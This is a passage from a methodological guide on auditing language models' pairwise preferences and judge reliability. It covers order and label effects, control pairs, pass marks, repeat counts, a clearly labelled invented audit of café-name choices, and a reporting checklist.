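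People's choices also depend on wording. Mazeika and colleagues cite psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people chose differently between the same public-health programmes when the question counted lives lost instead of lives saved. Ford and colleagues note that similar framing effects are well documented when people state what they would pay. If sensitivity to wording ruled out having preferences, most people would have no preferences on such questions.

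The comparison with people does not resolve the dispute, because framing effects may show that people often lack a settled preference too. The size of the effects also matters, and Ford and colleagues collected no human data to compare with their results. They report that gross violations of transitivity are rare in people once researchers allow for random variation in people's answers.

The claim that a preference depends on context is useful only if the tester can say which context matters. Suppose a model favours Copper Kettle under ten wordings about its own taste, and Blue Door under ten wordings about what customers would like. The tester can then predict the choice under an eleventh wording from whether it asks about the model's taste or the customers'. If the choice instead changes unpredictably among the ten wordings about taste, it depends on the exact wording, and each result gives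 a choice probability for that wording only.

By this standard, the political questionnaire supports the claim that GPT-3.5 answers further to the left in Spanish than in French. The gap on the economic scale was 2.6 to 3.0 points, whether the statements were official, newly translated or paraphrased. The questionnaire undermines the claim that the model shifts to the right between English and Spanish, because that shift remained with a new Spanish translation but disappeared when both languages used paraphrased statements.

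## Which tests to run, in what order, and where to set the pass mark

A tester should start by writing down the claim they want to make, because it determines which tests they need. "This model picks Copper Kettle over Blue Door when asked in these words" needs fewer tests to support than "this model prefers Copper Kettle". The steps below start with the one that takes the least work, and a bad result at any step can make the later ones pointless.

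| Step | Go on if | If not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send a few dozen requests and read the logs | The requests went out as intended and the parser reads nearly all the replies | Fix the script, prompt or parser, and drop pairs the model refuses to judge |
| 2. Ask control pairs | The model picks the obviously better option | Change the prompt or the model |
| 3. Repeat every pair in both orders | The model favours one option on a fair number of pairs | Report that the test found no clear choice |
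| 4. Cross the order with the labels | Position and label have little effect | Change the answer format, or claim only the average over all four presentations |
| 5. Vary the wording and access settings | The result stays the same | Limit the claim to the wordings and programs that produced it |
| 6. Retest on another day | The result stays the same | Attach a date to the claim and check whether the model has changed |

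### Logs and control pairs

Reading the logs early can save most of the budget. In one failed attempt at their replay experiment, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests, and all 100 replies were unusable because the setting that switches off reasoning had never reached the provider and every reply hit the length limit. Another time, two copies of their script ran at once and sent 285 requests in a round meant to have 100. Their scheduling check also let a round start after 10.6 minutes despite a two-hour rule, because it did not recognise the format of the request names. They recommend that a script stop whenever it encounters something it can't parse.

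If the model refuses to judge a few pairs, the tester can drop those pairs and list them. If it refuses many, the remaining pairs are a biased selection, so the tester should change the question. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) studies seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving different animals. It counts each unreadable reply as half a vote for each option. This keeps the number of votes equal across pairs, but it makes a pair that the model always refuses look like one on which it is evenly divided.

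A control pair with an obvious answer, such as Copper Kettle against Mouldy Sandwich, checks that the model has understood the question. Zhou and Ackerman's options included a similar check, since a model should prefer saving more members of a group to saving fewer. The number saved and the model's fitted value for the outcome had an average rank correlation of 0.9998.

The control pairs should differ in kind as well as in difficulty, because a tester who plants only one type of error could reach the wrong conclusion about the judge. Zhu and Zhang gave a judge lists of one correct solution and nine with planted arithmetic errors. The judge ranked the correct solution above 79% of those with errors of 0.1% to 1%, and above 99% of those with errors of 10% to 100%. The figure fell to 90% for even larger errors, and for large off-by-one mistakes the judge favoured the correct solution in only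 a third of 36 comparisons.

The tester should also include a few pairs of identical options. An uneven split on these pairs reflects a position or label effect, but the tester need not stop there, because a firm preference between two different options may outweigh that effect.

### Orders, labels, wordings and days

In step 3, the tester sends several repeats in each order and compares the two orders with the repeat baseline. If the choice probability is close to one half in both orders on nearly every pair, the tester can stop. If the order has little effect, the tester needs step 4 only when the claim extends beyond the usual layout, in which the first option is labelled A. If the model shows a position lock, step 4 shows whether it follows the letter or the position.

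Step 5 can start with two or three wordings on a random sample of the pairs. The tester should also vary the program, the system prompt and the reasoning setting if users will reach the model in different ways. A failure here doesn't invalidate the earlier results, but it limits the claim to the conditions tested.

A different model needs its own audit. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models estimate each occupation's exposure to AI by applying the same rubric to the same work tasks. The models' mean scores differed by a factor of up to 3.6, and agreement fell as low as 57%. In an analysis of US counties that used these scores, the estimated effect was significantly negative or slightly positive, depending on which language model had produced them.

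In step 6, the tester resends a fixed sample of the original requests. Waiting made no measurable difference in Zhu and Zhang's replays, but those replays covered only seven days. If the result has changed, the tester should repeat the control pairs and both option orders before combining data from the two dates.

### A ranking test that failed at 0.400

In their own study, Zhu and Zhang set the pass mark before collecting any data or measuring the noise. They wanted a model to rank four solutions to an arithmetic problem by the probability that each was correct, and they required the rankings from two rounds to have a median rank correlation of at least 0.90.

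The median was 0.400, and 29 of the 31 usable sets of four fell below 0.90. But the median change in the scores was only 0.0067 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the limit of 0.03 that Zhu and Zhang had set.

The rankings changed because many solutions had almost the same score. In the median set, the two closest scores differed by 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than a ten-millionth of the typical change between rounds. Twelve of the 32 sets contained exact ties. Zhu and Zhang attribute this to their task design. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so they could not be ranked by correctness.

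The pass mark of 0.90 was also stricter than it looks. With four solutions and no ties, a single swap between neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.80, so only an identical order passes. With ten solutions, five separate swaps between neighbours would still give 0.94.

Zhu and Zhang then simulated whether more calls would have helped. They treated the measured scores as true probabilities and replaced each with the average of many simulated yes-or-no answers. With 500 answers per score, which would have required 748,000 calls, the median correlation rose only to 0.57, and none of 500 simulated studies passed. Averaging reduces noise but can't separate solutions that have the same score.

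More calls do help when there is a stable order. In another simulation, Zhu and Zhang assumed that each ranking was a fixed order with occasional swaps between neighbours, as in their replay experiment. Two rankings from one call each matched exactly about 80% of the time, and two rankings that each combined five calls matched 98% of the time.

They draw a three-part rule from this failure:

1. Run a pilot to measure the noise and the gaps between options.
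2. Simulate how often a good instrument and a bad one would pass at different marks.
3. Fix the mark only if the good instrument passes at least 90% of the time and the bad one at most 10%.

If no mark meets both conditions, the tester needs more repeats, options that are further apart, or a more modest claim. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot using about 2% of their calls would have shown that neither this mark nor the 0.99 they required for next-day replays could be met. The result still depends on how the tester defines good and bad, and the 90% and 10% are conventions.

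They also advise using a rule fixed in advance to exclude pairs from a ranking test if their gaps are smaller than the noise. This is reasonable for checking whether a judge can tell good answers from bad ones. But in a preference study, near-ties are part of the result, and dropping them makes the model look more decisive than it is.

### Why 0.90 can't be a universal pass mark

A pass mark can be easy or hard to reach depending on the options. A repeat agreement of 0.90 would be impressive for two similar café names but poor when one name is clearly more appealing, as with Copper Kettle and Mouldy Sandwich. The right mark also depends on how people will use the result. Someone who needs only the average of a thousand verdicts can accept much noisier verdicts than someone who acts on a single one.

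Norman and colleagues propose a five-step protocol for judges: correct agreement for chance, swap the order of the answers, repeat at least three times without a cache, use at least two kinds of test set, and, if test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10. They measure position bias as the distance between one half and the share of comparisons that the first-listed answer wins. The check is a good idea, but 0.10 won't suit every study. A bias of 0.09 could mean that the first-listed answer wins 59% of the time. That does little harm if every pair appears in both orders and the tester averages the results, but it is a serious problem if one chatbot's answer is always listed first.

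For the effects of order, labels, wording or time, the tester can set an equivalence band and pass the instrument only if the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Zhu and Zhang set such bands before their replay experiment. They would count a difference below 0.03 between same-day and cross-day agreement as no effect of waiting, and a difference of 0.10 or more as a real effect. They would leave anything in between unclassified.

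The observed difference was 0.005 in both of Zhu and Zhang's experiments. In the first, the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.04, so its upper end was outside the band. Zhu and Zhang applied the band only to the estimate. If they had required the whole interval to fall inside the band, the first experiment would have been inconclusive. The second experiment had more rounds of requests, and its interval was entirely inside the band.

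Zhu and Zhang suggest setting the width of a band from the noise in the pilot, for example at the 95th percentile of the disagreement. A band set this way shows whether a change is unusual for that instrument, but not whether the change matters, and it is wider for noisier instruments. It is better to base the width on the claim being tested and use the pilot to estimate how many calls are needed for an interval that narrow.

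### Choosing the number of repeats

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, offers a formula for the number of repeats. The method sends the same question to a model several times and counts the brands it recommends. It then compares two variances: the variance between questions (σ_q²) and the variance between repeated answers to the same question (σ_r²). With n repeats, the reliability of a question's average is

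G = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_r²/n).

Setting G to 0.80, a conventional target, gives n = 4σ_r²/σ_q². The tester estimates both variances from a pilot.

The first version of the paper gave fixed tiers of 5, 10 and 15 runs. Żatuchin has withdrawn them because the figures behind them came from a synthetic data generator instead of the study's data. The recalculated results show why no fixed number of runs would work. For 250 different questions, the variance was 0.414 between questions and 0.080 between repeats, so a single run was enough. For five versions of one question about gifts, G was only 0.27 after five runs, and its interval of 0 to 0.52 was too wide to determine how many runs were needed.

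The formula can be adapted to choices between two options. If the tester decides by coin toss which option in each pair counts as 1 and which as 0, and the average repeat agreement is A, the variances are (2A − 1)/4 between pairs and (1 − A)/2 between repeats. The formula becomes

n = 8(1 − A) / (2A − 1).

This gives one repeat if A is 0.90, four if it is 0.77 and 16 if it is 0.60.

G measures how well the averages distinguish one question from another, so it rises when the questions are more varied, even if the model is no more consistent. It also doesn't show how many repeats a tester needs to detect a difference between two presentations. In Żatuchin's simulations of one question asked in two ways, five runs of each version detected a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time, and it took 15 to 25 runs to reach 80%. Żatuchin tested the protocol only on brand recommendations and is affiliated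 with a company that sells a product based on it.

### An invented audit of 1,440 calls

This audit and all its results are invented. The tester wants to know whether a model favours café names that mention a metal, such as Copper Kettle, over names that mention a colour, such as Blue Door.

The tester starts with 64 pairs. In the pilot, the model refuses to judge four of them because they include the names of real café chains. The tester lists these four and drops them, leaving 60. In 40 requests with obvious answers, the model always avoids names like Mouldy Sandwich. In 100 requests where both options are the same name, half of which list B first, the model answers "A" 64 times, so the letter itself probably affects its choice.

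The main test uses 60 pairs, two orders, two labelings and six repeats:

60 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 1,440 calls.

Before sending the prompts, the tester sets an equivalence band of plus or minus ten percentage points for both the position effect and the label effect. A ten-point effect moves a name's share five points above or below its average, so a name that averages more than 55% would keep its lead in both positions.

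The tester also needs a pass mark for naming a winner in an individual pair. The model answers each pair 24 times, 12 with each name labelled A, and a name has to reach the mark under both letters to win. The table shows how often three kinds of pair would produce a winner. In a "clear" choice, the model picks the favoured name 95% of the time.

| Wins needed out of 12, under each letter | Coin flip under both letters | Clear when labelled A, coin flip when labelled B | Clear under both letters |
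|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 7% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.07% | 1.9% | 96% |
| 12 | Under 0.001% | 0.01% | 29% |

With a pass mark of 7, nearly a third of the pairs where the model picks at random would appear to have a winner, while with a mark of 12, most pairs with a clear choice would fail. The tester chooses 10. Even if the model picked at random on all 60 pairs, this mark would produce only 0.04 false winners on average.

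The tester first sends the 720 requests in the usual layout, where the first option is A, and then decides whether to send the rest.

| First line | Second line | Metal name chosen, out of 360 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Metal name | B. Colour name | 270 | 75.0% |
| A. Colour name | B. Metal name | 198 | 55.0% |
| B. Metal name | A. Colour name | 212 | 58.9% |
| B. Colour name | A. Metal name | 256 | 71.1% |

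In the usual layout (the top two rows), swapping the names moves the metal name's share by 20 points. Identical requests agree 77% of the time, and requests with the names in a different order agree 71% of the time. That gap of 0.06 implies a typical shift of about 24 points per pair. The shift is too large to ignore, and the tester can't yet tell whether position or the letter causes it, so the other 720 requests are worth sending.

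With all four presentations, the tester can separate the effect of position from the effect of labels. The model chooses the metal name in 482 of 720 requests when that name comes first and in 454 of 720 when it comes second, a difference of 3.9 points. Resampling whole pairs gives a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.6, so the position effect is probably real but is within the band. The model chooses the metal name in 526 of 720 requests when that name is labelled A and in 410 of 720 when it is labelled B. The difference is 16.1 points, with an interval from 11 to 21, so the instrument fails the label test.

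Overall, the model picks the metal name in 936 of 1,440 requests, or 65%, with an interval from 57% to 73%. Since each name appears equally often under each letter, the label effect doesn't favour metal names as a group. The metal name reaches the pass mark in 23 of the 60 pairs, the colour name reaches it in 7, and the other 30 have no winner. Changing the label moves the metal name's share by about 3 percentage points in the pairs with a winner and about 29 in the rest.

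The tester reports the average over all four presentations for all 60 pairs, but names winners for only 30. Reporting only those 30 pairs would make metal names appear to win 77% of the time (23 out of 30).

The result is now worth testing with other wordings and on another day. If a paraphrase brought the metal name's share down to about 50%, the claim would apply only to the original wording. A tester who needs a verdict on every pair could ask the model to write out the name instead of a letter, but that would be a new test, so they would have to start again with the control pairs.

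### What a pass leaves open

A judge can pass a repeat test by making the same mistake every time, so a repeat test alone can miss position bias. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, 16 of them for both repeatability and position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992, but also the largest position bias, at 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.988, but had a bias of 0.125.

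A judge that also passes the swap test can still be wrong. GPT-5.4-mini had a position bias of only 0.013, but it agreed with the answer key on about 70% of comparisons in JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers. Guessing would give about 50%. A judge that passes on easy pairs may still fail on hard ones. Swapping the answers changed 7.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench.

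Consistent answers are also weak evidence that a model can stand in for people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. The models' answers fitted together too neatly, which can inflate standard measures of internal consistency beyond what the human data justify. A simple classifier could tell the models' answers from the employees' almost perfectly.

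For studies of preferences, the main question is whether the choices predict anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman used the Thurstonian method from *Utility Engineering* to fit a scale of values to each model's choices. The scales predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly.

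Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two entries in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes.

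| Comparison | Win rate of the first-named entry, ties excluded |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The interval for high-ranked outcomes was 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Urging the model to make an effort reliably improved results in 25 of the 28, so the judges could detect better work. A larger difference in fitted value did not help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays.

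This is good evidence that a ranking fitted to choices doesn't automatically describe what a model will work for. Zhou and Ackerman go further and conclude that these preferences do not act as incentives, but the interval is consistent with a small effect, and the judges declared a tie in more than half of the comparisons. The effort test is also an imperfect comparison, because developers train models to follow instructions, and a model may treat a promise from an imaginary sponsor quite differently. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A tester who wants to claim that a preference guides a behaviour therefore has to test that behaviour.

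### What to report

Zhu and Zhang's checklist has 24 items, and they ask testers to write "unmeasured" where they have no result. For choices between two options, a shorter list covers the essentials:

- the claim, the pass marks, and when the tester fixed them
- the pilot results and the simulation behind each pass mark
- the full prompts, the program, the system prompt, and the temperature, reasoning and seed settings
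- the model name requested, the name returned, any system fingerprint, and the dates
- the number of pairs, presentations and repeats, with the counts for each pair in each presentation
- the number of ties, refusals and unreadable replies, and how the tester scored them
- the results of the control pairs
- the repeat agreement within each presentation and the agreement between presentations
- the position and label effects, with confidence intervals based on whole pairs
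- the results for each wording, program and day
- every pair or run that the tester excluded, and why
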